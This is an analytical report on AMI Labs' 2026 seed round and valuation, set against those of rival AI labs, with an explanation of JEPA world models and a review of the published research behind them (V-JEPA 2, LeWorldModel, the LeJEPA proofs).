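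In April, Ineffable Intelligence raised a larger seed round than AMI's. Discovery Loop passed both on 2 December 2026 with a $1.2 billion round led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures. Its more than 200 individual investors include AMI's founder, LeCun, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li.

Fourth place is probably right, but no complete list exists to confirm it. On 30 November FundingWatcher (2026), a start-up database, still listed Ineffable's round as the largest seed of the previous 12 months, so it is unlikely that anyone else had raised more than $1.1 billion. A seed round between AMI's and Ineffable's in size could still have gone unnoticed. FundingWatcher also counts only companies whose latest round is a seed, so it would miss one that had since raised a Series A.

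Jeff Bezos also co-founded an industrial AI company, Project Prometheus. Press reports in November 2025 put its starting funds at $6.2 billion, part of it Bezos's own money. Rankings of seed rounds generally leave it out. If it is included, AMI's round ranks fifth.

### Was AMI cheaper than the American labs?

AMI's valuation was about an eighth lower than the other labs' on a pre-money basis, which gives the best comparison, if the published figures for those labs are mostly post-money, as they appear to be. The clearest case is humans&, whose $4.48 billion valuation would be an odd figure to negotiate but is exactly the sum of a $4.0 billion pre-money valuation and a $480 million investment.

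Subtracting the new money in the same way also gives about $4.0 billion for SSI, Unconventional AI and Recursive, and Ineffable's lawyers published a pre-money valuation of $4.0 billion. The five companies have very different plans, and one of them designs chips, so five separate estimates of their prospects are unlikely to have matched by chance. More likely, $4 billion became the customary price of a new lab with an impressive team, and founders asked for the valuation that earlier labs had received.

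AMI's pre-money valuation was $3.5 billion, 12.5% less than $4.0 billion. At the higher valuation, it would have sold 20.5% of the company to raise the same amount instead of 22.7%, so existing shareholders gave up about two percentage points more. Currency may explain the difference. AMI had been negotiating in euros since December, and its valuation was a round €3 billion, while American founders may have wanted a round number in dollars, which was slightly higher.

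Other explanations for AMI's lower valuation are weaker. Being in Europe can't have reduced it much, because Ineffable is in London and got the full $4.0 billion valuation. The size of the round doesn't explain it either, since Ineffable raised slightly more than AMI.

If Thinking Machines' $12 billion valuation was post-money, investors valued the company at $10 billion before the round, almost three times AMI's pre-money valuation. At $10 billion pre-money, AMI would have sold only 9.3% of itself to raise $1.03 billion.

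### Does the share sold vary less than the price?

Carta's data showed that ordinary seed rounds sell close to a fifth of the company even as valuations vary. At first glance, the large rounds seem to follow a similar pattern. Their reported valuations vary twelvefold, from about $1 billion to $12 billion, while the largest share sold is only a little over twice the smallest.

But that result depends almost entirely on World Labs and Thinking Machines. Among the four rounds from December 2025 to May 2026 with reported valuations, the pattern is reversed. Unconventional AI, humans&, AMI and Recursive had post-money valuations between $4.48 billion and $4.65 billion, less than 4% apart, while the share of the company sold ranged from under 11% at Unconventional AI and humans& to 22.7% at AMI. If the valuations reported for Unconventional AI and humans& were pre-money, their post-money valuations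 would be nearer $5 billion, and the range would still be narrow.

The companies in this group had nearly the same valuation and differed mainly in how much they raised. Similarly, AMI's round grew by 78% over the winter while its reported valuation hardly moved. AMI's founders could apparently have raised half as much at about the same valuation, as humans& did, and kept roughly 10% more of the company.

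### Which founders command the most?

The highest valuations went to companies founded by people who had recently held top technical jobs at OpenAI. Murati's company was valued at $12 billion when it was five months old. Sutskever's company, SSI, was valued at $5 billion in September 2024, when valuations were lower, and at $32 billion seven months later. World Labs, founded by Li, one of the best-known academics in AI, was valued at about $1 billion, also in September 2024. AMI Labs, founded by LeCun, a Turing Award winner, was valued at $3.5 billion before the new money.

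Investors may value recent experience of building commercial language models more than scientific honours. That would make sense, since language models were already bringing in billions of dollars a year, and LeCun was proposing to build something else. But investors were also paying for Murati's larger team. Thinking Machines had hired about 30 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and other competitors by its launch in February 2025.

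LeCun's fame doesn't seem to have raised AMI's valuation above the usual level. The founders of humans&, who came from companies such as Anthropic, xAI and Google, are far less well known outside the field, yet their valuation appears to have been half a billion dollars higher. LeCun's name may instead have attracted enough investors to fill a round twice the size of theirs at nearly the same valuation.

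Murati also obtained stronger control than AMI's founders. The founding shareholders of Thinking Machines have 100 times as many votes per share as ordinary shareholders, while AMI's special shares carry ten times as many votes as its ordinary shares. Murati's vote can also decide any matter before the board. Investors accepted these terms and paid almost three times AMI's price, which suggests they were competing hard to invest.

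Discovery Loop could be a useful test of how much a famous founder adds to a lab's valuation in late 2026. Dean started it with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all long-time Google researchers, and three members of the team hold the ACM Prize in Computing. But the company didn't disclose its valuation, according to the investment news site HedgeCo's *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). At the usual valuation of $4.0 billion, it would have sold 23% of the company, and at Thinking Machines' $10 billion, about 11%.

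### What does $86 million per employee mean?

AMI raised $1.03 billion with twelve employees, or about $86 million per employee. SSI had already raised more per employee.

| Company | Money raised | Staff | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | $1.0 billion | 10 | $100 million |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | 12 | $86 million |
| Thinking Machines | $2.0 billion | About 30 | $67 million |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.0 billion | About 24 | $42 million |
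| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 43 | $28 million |

The headcount for Flapping Airplanes is approximate because *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) gives no exact number. The figure for Thinking Machines is probably too high, because the company had 30 people in February 2025 and must have hired more by July.

The amount raised per employee mostly reflects when a company announced its round. Discovery Loop interviewed more than 400 people and hired its team before announcing, whereas AMI hired after its announcement. AMI's figure for the same round falls to $38 million with the 27 names on The French Tech Journal's later staff list, and to $21 million with the 50 employees it reportedly wanted by September. If the twelve people counted in March didn't include the six founders, AMI had 18 people then and the figure was $57 million.

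The ratio also divides several years of funding by the number of staff on a single day, and most of that money will go on computing. In the earlier example, a 100-person lab spends $210 million a year, or $2.1 million per employee, of which $1.5 million pays for processors. That is far more than an ordinary software company spends per employee, but it is a believable budget for a research lab, unlike $86 million per person.

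SSI's later history shows this more clearly. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) reports that SSI had only 33 people listed on LinkedIn in July 2026. PitchBook counted $7 billion of funding by then, or $212 million per person. The two rounds the press has described in detail total just $3 billion, so PitchBook's figure may include money that SSI never announced. SSI could hardly spend either amount on salaries for 33 people.

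Headcount is more useful for judging how much the price depended on particular people. AMI's pre-money valuation works out at $292 million per employee, or $583 million per founder, and any of these people could resign.

### World Labs' billion-dollar round

World Labs raised $1 billion in February 2026, about three weeks before AMI's announcement, for work on the same broad subject. However, this was not a seed round. World Labs was about two years old, had already raised $230 million, and had a product called Marble.

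World Labs announced on 12 November 2025 that anyone could use its Marble system (*Marble*, 2025). Marble turns text, images, video or a rough 3D layout into a 3D scene that users can edit, expand and export. World Labs aimed it at game studios, visual effects, design and robotics. It is therefore close to the content generators that AMI contrasted with its own models in the December pitch deck.

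World Labs didn't publish a valuation for the February round. Earlier press reports mentioned a valuation of about $5 billion. If that included the new money, the pre-money valuation was again $4.0 billion, 14% above AMI's. If it didn't, the pre-money valuation was about $5 billion, 43% above AMI's.

On the first reading, two years of work and a finished product were worth just $500 million more than AMI's plans. Investors may have thought that Marble would earn little and that both companies' main opportunity was still to come. Or they may have paid AMI in advance for future success. The second possibility should worry AMI's shareholders more, because AMI could build something as good as Marble and still be worth little more than they paid.

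### What happened to the earlier labs?

By late 2026, three of the labs were at least a year and a half old, and all three were still operating. As far as outsiders can tell, their valuations had risen much faster than their sales.

Thinking Machines has produced the most. In October 2025 it launched Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt existing open models to their own needs. The lab's first model, Inkling, followed in July 2026, about 17 months after the company's launch. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Thinking Machines Inkling* that the lab admitted it wasn't the best model available and promoted it as a starting point for companies to customise. Several outlets ranked it the strongest open model from outside China, although the lab had borrowed its basic design from one Chinese model and used another to generate training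 data. A smaller successor, Inkling 2 Mini, came out in November.

This record is respectable for a young company but modest for $2 billion in funding. The lab hasn't disclosed its revenue. If AMI also took 17 months from registration to its first large model, it would release the model in May 2027.

Thinking Machines has also lost many of its people. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Стаценко (2026) reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had left by November, some for Meta.

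The company's valuation still rose. *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, in The Information, reported that the company was negotiating to raise at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion or more, with Accel, an existing investor, in talks to lead. In September, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) cited a later report that put the amount at $5 billion to $6 billion. The company was still preparing the round in November. Investors may have first paid for the team, but they were now prepared to pay more than three times as much after a third of it had left. Perhaps they think Murati can replace the people who left, or that the models and computing contracts now matter more.

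SSI has sold nothing, and it doesn't intend to sell AI products soon. Daniel Gross, one of its three founders, left in June 2025. SSI keeps its research secret, so outsiders can't judge its progress. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), Nvidia made a substantial investment in July 2026 after seeing some of that research, and SSI expected to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. The companies didn't publish the amount, but Bloomberg and the Financial Times put it at $5 billion. A month later, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that a first product might be close.

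World Labs is the only one of the three to have agreed to a sale. It accepted AMD's offer in September 2026 and announced that Li would become AMD's chief scientist and that her co-founders Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall would help her lead the team there. The announcement gave no price, so it is unclear whether investors made money. The two companies expected to complete the deal by the end of the year. World Labs kept working in the meantime and released its next model, Atlas, on its website in November.

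Flapping Airplanes is younger, but its valuation has also risen. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reported that its October valuation was four times its January valuation. That multiple overstates the first investors' gain if the $6 billion includes the new money. An early investor's gain, before any further dilution, is the new pre-money valuation divided by the old post-money valuation, which here is $5 billion ÷ $1.5 billion, or 3.3 times. The table applies this formula to all four labs and treats the reported valuations as post-money unless it specifies otherwise.

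| Lab | First valuation | Latest known price | Gain on paper | Products by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | $5 billion (September 2024) | $32 billion (April 2025) | 6.0 times | None |
| Thinking Machines | $12 billion (July 2025) | $40 billion pre-money (in talks) | 3.3 times | Tinker, Inkling |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.5 billion (January 2026) | $6 billion (October 2026) | 3.3 times | None |
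| World Labs | Just over $1 billion (September 2024) | Sale to AMD, price not announced | Unknown | Marble, Atlas |

These figures give no evidence that releasing a product raised a lab's valuation. SSI had the biggest gain, a sixfold rise in seven months, though it had released nothing and the public learned almost nothing about its work in that time. Its valuation must have risen because of what investors saw in private or because they were willing to pay more for AI companies in general.

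Nvidia's part in the later deals also makes the prices harder to interpret. It would supply about half of Thinking Machines' new money, and in March 2026 Thinking Machines agreed to install Nvidia computing systems that draw a gigawatt, enough electricity for a large city. An investor that gets part of its money back through chip sales can afford to pay more for the shares. But Accel doesn't sell chips, and its interest at $40 billion suggests that Nvidia's involvement doesn't fully explain the price.

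### How much can ten rounds prove?

Ten rounds are enough to show that AMI's price was normal for its time. Several labs raised money on similar terms within a few months, and AMI was slightly cheaper than most of them. The objection that $3.5 billion was absurd for a company of twelve people therefore applies to the whole market.

The five labs' shared price of $4.0 billion is weaker evidence that the price was right than it seems, because investors may not have reached it independently. They know what others have paid, and some took part in several of these rounds. Andreessen Horowitz, a large Californian venture capital firm, backed both SSI and Thinking Machines, and Nvidia has invested in SSI, Thinking Machines and AMI.

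The survival of the older labs is even weaker evidence. Suppose that half of all such labs failed within two years, each independently of the others. Three labs would then all survive one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½), which is not especially rare. A lab with a billion dollars can also last two years without succeeding, as long as it doesn't spend the money too quickly.

The sample is also biased, because the table includes only labs that raised very large sums. Scientists who asked for a billion dollars and got nothing, or settled for $50 million, don't appear in it. All ten rounds also took place within 27 months, while investors were eager to fund AI, so they don't show how such labs would cope if that changed. The paper gains of SSI and Thinking Machines depend on the same eagerness, since neither company's investors have been able to test the price by selling the whole business. World Labs'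 investors will be the first to do so when AMD completes its purchase.

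## What has the lab produced since the round?

By early December 2026, almost nine months after announcing the round, AMI appeared to have released no product, model or code under its own name. It had a New York office, a medical partner and two preliminary agreements in Abu Dhabi. The best public evidence on whether its method works comes from LeCun's former team at Meta and from his university collaborators.

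### How does JEPA work?

A JEPA model makes its predictions with two neural networks. The encoder turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers. The predictor uses that list and a planned action to predict the list the encoder will produce from the next frame.

Suppose the training data includes a video of a robot pushing a cup. The encoder turns the frame before the push into the list (0.2, 0.5), though real lists are much longer. The predictor takes this list and the action "push right" and predicts (0.4, 0.5). The encoder turns the frame after the push into (0.5, 0.5), so the first number in the prediction was off by 0.1. Training adjusts both networks slightly to shrink this gap, then repeats this with a very large number of other frames.

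Researchers call the size of the gap the loss:

loss = ‖pred(enc(oₜ), aₜ) − enc(oₜ₊₁)‖²

Here oₜ and aₜ are the observation and the action at time t, and enc and pred are the encoder and the predictor. The bars and the square mean subtracting one list from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. In the example, the loss is 0.1² + 0² = 0.01.

A JEPA encoder can lower its loss by leaving unpredictable details out of the list. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. The encoder may also leave out something a robot needs, because predictable lists lower the loss whether or not they are useful.

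### How do researchers prevent collapse?

In the extreme case, the encoder leaves out everything. If it produced (0, 0) from every frame, the predictor could always predict (0, 0), and the loss would be zero. The model would have perfect predictions and no way to tell a cup from a wall. Researchers call this collapse, and they have three main ways to prevent it:

- **Use a slower copy of the encoder.** In V-JEPA 2, the predictor tries to match the output of a second encoder, whose settings are a running average of the first one's. Training never adjusts the second encoder directly, which makes it harder for the networks to settle on the same empty answer. This works in practice, but the theory behind it is still limited.
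- **Keep the encoder fixed.** DINO-World Model, one of the projects in AMI's December pitch deck, borrows an encoder that Meta had already trained on about 124 million images, and trains only the predictor. A fixed encoder can't collapse, but it also can't learn anything new that a task requires.
- **Penalise lists that are too similar.** An earlier JEPA model, PLDM, adds several penalties to the loss. Its developers have to balance six weights against each other, and training can be unstable.

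*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the last of these methods to a single penalty, which pushes the encoder's lists to follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) in every direction. During training, the program picks 1,024 random directions, measures how far each list lies along each one, and tests whether the results form a bell curve. A collapsed encoder would produce a single spike and receive a large penalty. The researchers only have to tune one weight, which sets how much the penalty counts compared with the prediction error.

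### How would a robot choose an action?

A trained model only makes predictions, so the robot needs a separate procedure to turn them into a plan. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel use nearly the same one:

1. The encoder turns two pictures into lists, one of the current scene and one of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf.
2. A program generates hundreds of random action sequences, and the predictor works out which list each would lead to.
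3. The program keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal's list, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats this several times.
4. The robot carries out the start of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

In LeWorldModel's tests, the program generated 300 sequences in each round, kept the best 30 and ran up to 30 rounds. Planning again matters because later predictions build on earlier ones, so errors accumulate. A model that got each step right 95% of the time would get 20 steps in a row right only 36% of the time.

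LeCun argues that this design makes JEPA systems easier to control than language models. He told Newsweek that, given a goal, "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals", as VentureBeat reported. This is true in that the procedure only searches for actions that end near the goal. But it measures nearness with the encoder's lists, so if the encoder doesn't record which way a cup is facing, a plan that puts the cup down the wrong way round can still score as a success. The basic procedure also compares only the end of the plan with the goal, so it doesn't rule out knocking over a glass on the way unless someone adds a penalty for that.

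### What did V-JEPA 2 achieve?

V-JEPA 2 is the strongest published evidence that the method works on real machines, but LeCun and Rabbat co-authored it at Meta, before AMI existed.

The Meta team trained the model in two stages. They first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters to predict the missing parts of clips, using more than a million hours of internet video. This stage didn't need data about actions, so the team could use ordinary video. They then kept the encoder unchanged and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video and movement data from a robot arm.

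They tested the result on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. For comparison, they adapted Octo, an existing model that learns to control robots by imitating recorded demonstrations. The table gives average success rates across both laboratories.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
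| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

In the cup task, V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 16 of 20 trials and Octo in 3, which is enough to show a real difference. Twenty trials per task are too few for finer comparisons. For example, V-JEPA 2 placed the box in 80% of trials in one laboratory and 50% in the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

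The team also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, Nvidia's generative video model, in one of the laboratories. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action, even though it considered ten times as many possibilities in each round. This supports LeCun's argument that predicting video in detail is wasteful when the aim is to act. However, Meta's researchers adapted both rival models themselves and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so Nvidia's engineers might have got better results from it.

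Even V-JEPA 2 was far from ready for a factory. A pick-and-place task took 18 steps, so the robot spent nearly five minutes computing its movements. The researchers also had to supply a picture of the final result and two of intermediate stages, with the object in the gripper and then near its destination. The model could misjudge directions when the camera didn't show the robot's base, so they tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well.

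The model also did well on tests without a robot. In videos of people cooking, it had to predict what a person would do one second later. Its five best guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Its accuracy fell when it had to look further ahead. When connected to a language model, the kind of system LeCun criticises, it also set records at answering questions about videos among models of the same size, 8 billion parameters in all.

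### Would a bigger version be much better?

AMI plans to train on more than 100 million videos, compared with 22 million for V-JEPA 2. Assran and colleagues measured the effect of such increases on six tests of recognising actions and objects. Raising the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million improved average accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, out of a total gain of 4.0 points that brought it to 88.2%. A model more than three times as large added 1.5 points, longer training added 0.8, and longer, sharper video added most of the rest.

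On these figures, a further fivefold increase in videos would improve the scores only slightly. But the scores were already high, and recognising an action is different from planning one, so a small gain in recognition might make a larger difference to a robot, or none. Nobody has published equivalent measurements for planning at the scale AMI has in mind, which leaves a gap in the case for spending a billion dollars.

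V-JEPA 2 was cheap to train by the standards of large AI models. The team estimated that training its largest version at full length and resolution throughout would have taken about 60 years on a single chip. Using short, low-resolution clips for most of the training cut this by a factor of 8.4, to about seven years. That would cost about $230,000 at the B200 contract price above of $32,000 per chip per year, and the team used older chips. AMI could afford to repeat that training run thousands of times, though a research lab also pays for many failed experiments.

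### What does LeWorldModel add?

Maes and colleagues published LeWorldModel in March 2026, the month of AMI's announcement. Its main advance is training the encoder and predictor together from raw video without collapse, using only the prediction loss and the bell-curve penalty. The model has only about 15 million parameters and trains on one processor in a few hours, which would cost less than $50 at the B200 price.

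The researchers tested it on four simulated tasks:

- moving a dot between two rooms through a door
- moving a two-jointed arm into a set position
- pushing a T-shaped block into place
- picking up a cube with a robot arm and moving it

For each task, the model learned from 10,000 or 20,000 recorded attempts, without being given the goal. It beat both PLDM and DINO-World Model at moving the arm and pushing the block. With the block, its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's. DINO-World Model did slightly better with the cube, and both of the other models did better in the two rooms.

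The loss in the two rooms is surprising because that was the easiest task. Maes and colleagues suggest that the bell-curve penalty caused it. A dot's position takes only two numbers to describe, but the penalty requires a long list of numbers to vary in every direction, so the encoder has to fill a large space with very little information, which may distort that space. Industrial data might cause the same problem if a machine has thousands of sensor readings but only a few things that change.

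LeWorldModel's clearest advantage is speed. It planned in less than a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-World Model. It is faster because it represents a whole picture with 192 numbers, so its predictor processes much less information for each action sequence the program considers. V-JEPA 2, by comparison, uses about 360,000 numbers per frame in its robot experiments.

The researchers also trained simple programs to read physical facts from those 192 numbers. The programs could recover the position of the T-shaped block almost perfectly and its angle fairly well. In the cube task, they had trouble recovering which way the cube was turned, as did the programs trained on the two rival models. This is a practical weakness, because a robot that can't tell how an object is turned will struggle to fit parts together.

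In another test, they changed a recording so that an object suddenly jumped to a random place, and measured how far the next frame was from the model's prediction. The error rose sharply in all three tasks. When an object changed colour instead, the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance. This suggests the model had learned something about how objects move, although a sudden jump is easy to detect.

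LeWorldModel plans only a short way ahead, and it needs recordings with every action labeled. The planning limit may be easier to overcome. The French Tech Journal describes a related method, HWM, in which one world model plans large steps, which become intermediate goals for a second model that plans small steps. According to the tracker, this raised pick-and-place success on a real arm from 0% to 70% with a single picture of the goal. V-JEPA 2 needed three pictures to reach 65% to 80%, so if the result holds up, HWM removes one of that system's main weaknesses.

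### What did the May preprints find?

On 25 May 2026, LeCun and two academic colleagues posted *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026), a mathematical study of LeJEPA, the version of JEPA that uses the bell-curve penalty. They examined whether the lists of numbers LeJEPA produces correspond to the facts that determine what happens in a scene.

For a video of a swinging pendulum, those facts are the angle and the speed. An encoder could learn lists that predict the next list well but mix angle and speed in a complicated way, which would make them hard to plan with. Klindt and colleagues proved that LeJEPA avoids this in a broad class of worlds. Its encoder mixes the true quantities only linearly, so one fixed weighted sum of the encoder's numbers gives the angle and another gives the speed.

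The proof applies to worlds where the same rules govern every change, with some random noise added at each step. *LeJEPA* (Miller, 2026) states that the hidden quantities must also follow a bell curve. Many real quantities don't, such as whether a valve is open or closed. The rules can also change, as when a machine wears out and behaves differently from one year to the next. LeJEPA could still work here, as LeWorldModel did on simulated tasks that don't meet the conditions exactly, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

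The proof gives the method stronger theoretical support than it had when investors bought their shares. It doesn't show how much data or computing a company would need to model an aircraft engine. Such proofs also generally apply when training reaches the best possible result, which seldom happens in practice.

A second preprint from the same few days was less encouraging. Its benchmark showed current world models to be brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), which attributed both preprints to LeCun's "research circle". The newsletter siliconsandstudio went further in *TECH-EXTRA*, writing that every model released so far stops resembling the real world "almost as soon as you start it".

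This criticism is overstated for short tasks. V-JEPA 2's predictions were good enough for a robot to move a cup, because the robot took a new picture after every action and could correct its movements. It is more serious for long forecasts. A manufacturer that wants to know how an engine will perform in six months can't wait for new readings to correct the prediction.

### How much of this research is AMI's own?

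None of this work shows what AMI's staff have done with the money. V-JEPA 2 came from Meta, with some authors from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. LeWorldModel lists authors from Mila and the Université de Montréal, New York University, Brown University and a Samsung laboratory. It lists LeCun as a New York University professor. The French Tech Journal credits LeWorldModel partly to Meta, but the paper lists nobody from the company.

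Samsung owns shares in AMI, and LeCun is an author of both LeWorldModel and the May proof, so the research isn't entirely separate from the company. AMI can build on the results, but so can its competitors, because Meta's code and LeWorldModel's code are both public. AMI's advantage would have to come from people who know the method unusually well, from data that others can't get, or from work it hasn't shown.

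### How has the company grown since March?

AMI has not published a headcount, and press figures lag behind its hiring. Tech Times still described a team of roughly a dozen in June, but it may have been repeating the number from March. The French Tech Journal's undated list of 27 names suggests that the team has more than doubled, but there is no good evidence that it reached the reported target of 50.

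Reports on the offices also conflict. Nolan (2026) wrote in March that AMI already had all four, while Tech Times wrote in June that the three outside Paris were still planned. The New York office was open by the autumn. Forlini (2026) described meeting LeCun at a SoHo café around the corner from it.

Nabla remains the only named partner that expects to use AMI's models in a particular product area. Fortune (2025) reported that early access to the technology was meant to help Nabla develop AI that the US Food and Drug Administration could certify. VentureBeat described the aim as simulating "operational complexity" and reducing the mental load on medical staff. This description is too vague to show what the software would do, and neither company appears to have announced a result.

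The October memoranda with G42 and Analog gave AMI possible partners in Abu Dhabi, but neither company is known to have committed to pay. AMI has announced no new funding round.

### Has AMI kept its promise of openness?

In September, Michael Rabbat described AMI as still in a research and building phase and declined to name a product or give a timetable. Servan (2026) reported in *World models : le grand flou sur le business* that when Rabbat was asked at the All In conference what AMI was preparing, he said the company would talk about it when it was ready.

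Companies building world models tell even their suppliers little. Alex de Vigan, who runs the data supplier Physicl, told the press that he knew his data was useful to these companies but not exactly what they used it for, and that he could make better data if they told him more. His complaint was about the field in general, so it doesn't prove that AMI is more secretive than its rivals.

This fits poorly with AMI's plans, reported in March, to publish its findings and release much of its code. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* even called the company's approach an open-source path to human-level reasoning. AMI's founders do talk openly about the method. LeCun presented it at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). The same week, 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* summarised Pascale Fung's case for JEPA at ICML,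 a leading machine learning conference, as a claim that it has a natural structural advantage over generative world models.

Rabbat's silence about customers and products doesn't by itself break the promise, since a company can keep those private and still publish its research. The lack of papers and code under AMI's name is the stronger complaint, but it may be too early to hold that against the company. LeCun said in March that the first year would go to research, and large models take months to train.

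Servan thinks the silence is deliberate. If AMI named its most promising market, other world-model companies, or even OpenAI and Anthropic, could enter it first. AMI also has enough money that it doesn't need to choose a market publicly yet. That's plausible, but AMI hasn't confirmed it, and a lab with nothing ready to show would also stay silent.

AMI will face a harder choice when it finishes AMI Video, the large model it promised investors. Publishing the complete model would let outsiders test it against V-JEPA 2 on the same robot tasks and would keep the promise that attracts academic researchers, but it would also give competitors the most expensive thing AMI has made. If AMI published only a paper, outsiders would have to rely largely on AMI's own tests.

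## Can a $3.5 billion valuation be justified before there is a product?

AMI's valuation was normal for a new AI lab in March 2026, but its seed investors will do well only if the company becomes exceptionally valuable. If later rounds halve their stake, AMI has to be worth about $91 billion for them to make ten times their money, which is more than three times Mistral's valuation in September 2026.

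### Why the usual methods don't work

Investors normally value a company from its sales or its expected profits. A software company with sales of $100 million a year might be valued at ten times that, or $1 billion. AMI had no sales, so the same calculation would value it at zero.

A forecast doesn't help much either. Suppose AMI will be worth $100 billion in ten years if its method works and nothing if it doesn't. An investor who wants a 15% annual return would pay $24.7 billion today for a certain $100 billion in ten years (100 ÷ 1.15¹⁰), $1.2 billion for a 5% chance of it, and $4.9 billion for a 20% chance. An investor could defend either probability, because nobody has good data on how often a new approach to AI replaces the leading one.

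AMI and its investors therefore derived the valuation from the amount raised and the share sold, as in an ordinary seed round. Selling between 20% and 25% of AMI for €890 million meant a post-money valuation between €3.6 billion and €4.5 billion, and they agreed on €3.89 billion. Investors could then compare this with the customary $4.0 billion pre-money valuation in rival deals. None of these steps involves an estimate of AMI's future earnings, so if the rival deals were overpriced, AMI's was too.

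In *Yann LeCun's AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*, Nick Patience (2026) wrote that investors were paying mainly for "scientific credibility and long-term option value". Patience is an analyst at Futurum, a research firm that works for many technology companies. Option value means that investors can lose only what they put in, while their possible gain has no upper limit. This description is fair, but it fits every ambitious research lab and doesn't explain why AMI should be valued at $3.5 billion instead of $1 billion.

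### What would AMI have to be worth?

The value AMI needs to reach depends on the return investors want and on how much of their stake survives later rounds:

required value = return multiple × post-money valuation ÷ fraction of the stake left

AMI's post-money valuation was $4.53 billion. If AMI sold 20% of the company in each of three later rounds, seed investors would keep about half of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). AMI would then have to be worth $90.6 billion (10 × $4.53 billion ÷ 0.5) for them to make a tenfold return.

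| Return to seed investors | Required value with no later rounds | Required value if later rounds halve the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Money back | $4.5 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 3 times | $13.6 billion | $27.2 billion |
| 10 times | $45.3 billion | $90.6 billion |

Early investors may want a tenfold return because they lose money on many of their companies and need a few large gains to make up for it. If AMI had a 10% chance of a tenfold return and every other outcome paid nothing, its investors would only get their money back on average (0.1 × 10 = 1).

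Investors would also have waited years for that return. According to *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the company, AMI isn't expected to have a product to sell for around five years. Money growing at 15% a year would double in five years, grow 2.7 times in seven and quadruple in ten. To match that, the chance of a tenfold return would have to be 20% if it took five years, 27% if it took seven and 40% if it took ten.

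### The case for the price

Even sceptics accept that the team's expertise is rare. Patience called it "genuinely unusual for a company of this age and size". Few people have trained large world models, and AMI employs several who did so at Meta. Another company would find it hard to put together a similar team.

The possible market is also very large. In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun told Gamble that AMI's models were for "any situation where you need an intelligent system to run something physical", such as a factory or a power grid. Stothard, whose firm invested in AMI, argued that language models "structurally cannot touch" these markets.

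How much AMI could charge matters more than the size of the market. Suppose a chemical plant with costs of $500 million a year used AMI's software to cut them by 2%. It would save $10 million a year and might pay AMI half of that. If investors valued AMI at ten times its annual sales, a $91 billion valuation would require $9.1 billion in sales, or about 1,800 such customers. The world has enough large plants to make this possible, but each would probably need its own data, trials and safety checks.

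AMI is also unlike most of what AI investors already own. At the RAISE Summit in July, LeCun described Silicon Valley as stuck in "a trench that everybody is digging", with each company afraid of falling behind if it moved away from LLMs (The French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*). A fund with large holdings in LLM companies might accept a lower expected return from AMI, because AMI could gain if LLMs stalled. AMI would offer only partial protection, because a collapse in the value of LLM companies would probably make it harder for every AI lab to raise money.

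LeCun also expects customers to want a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese, because a political decision could cut off their access to a foreign model. The French Tech Journal puts AMI's investors at roughly 40% European, 33% American and 27% Asian, but doesn't specify whether it is counting investors or the money they invested. Patience accepted that AMI had an advantage here, despite its dependence on Nvidia's chips.

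### What could investors recover in a sale?

If AMI's research fails, a larger company might still buy it for its staff. The nearest recent example is World Labs' sale to AMD, though World Labs had not failed. World Labs didn't announce the price, but Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* that AMD would pay $8.2 billion, all in its own shares. The deal still needed regulators' approval.

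Investors who bought World Labs shares in February, at a reported valuation of about $5 billion, would gain 64% if that valuation included the new money and 37% if it didn't. Both gains assume that AMD's shares hold their value. AMD had invested in World Labs twice before agreeing to buy it, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*. Nvidia, Samsung or another of AMI's strategic investors could buy AMI in the same way.

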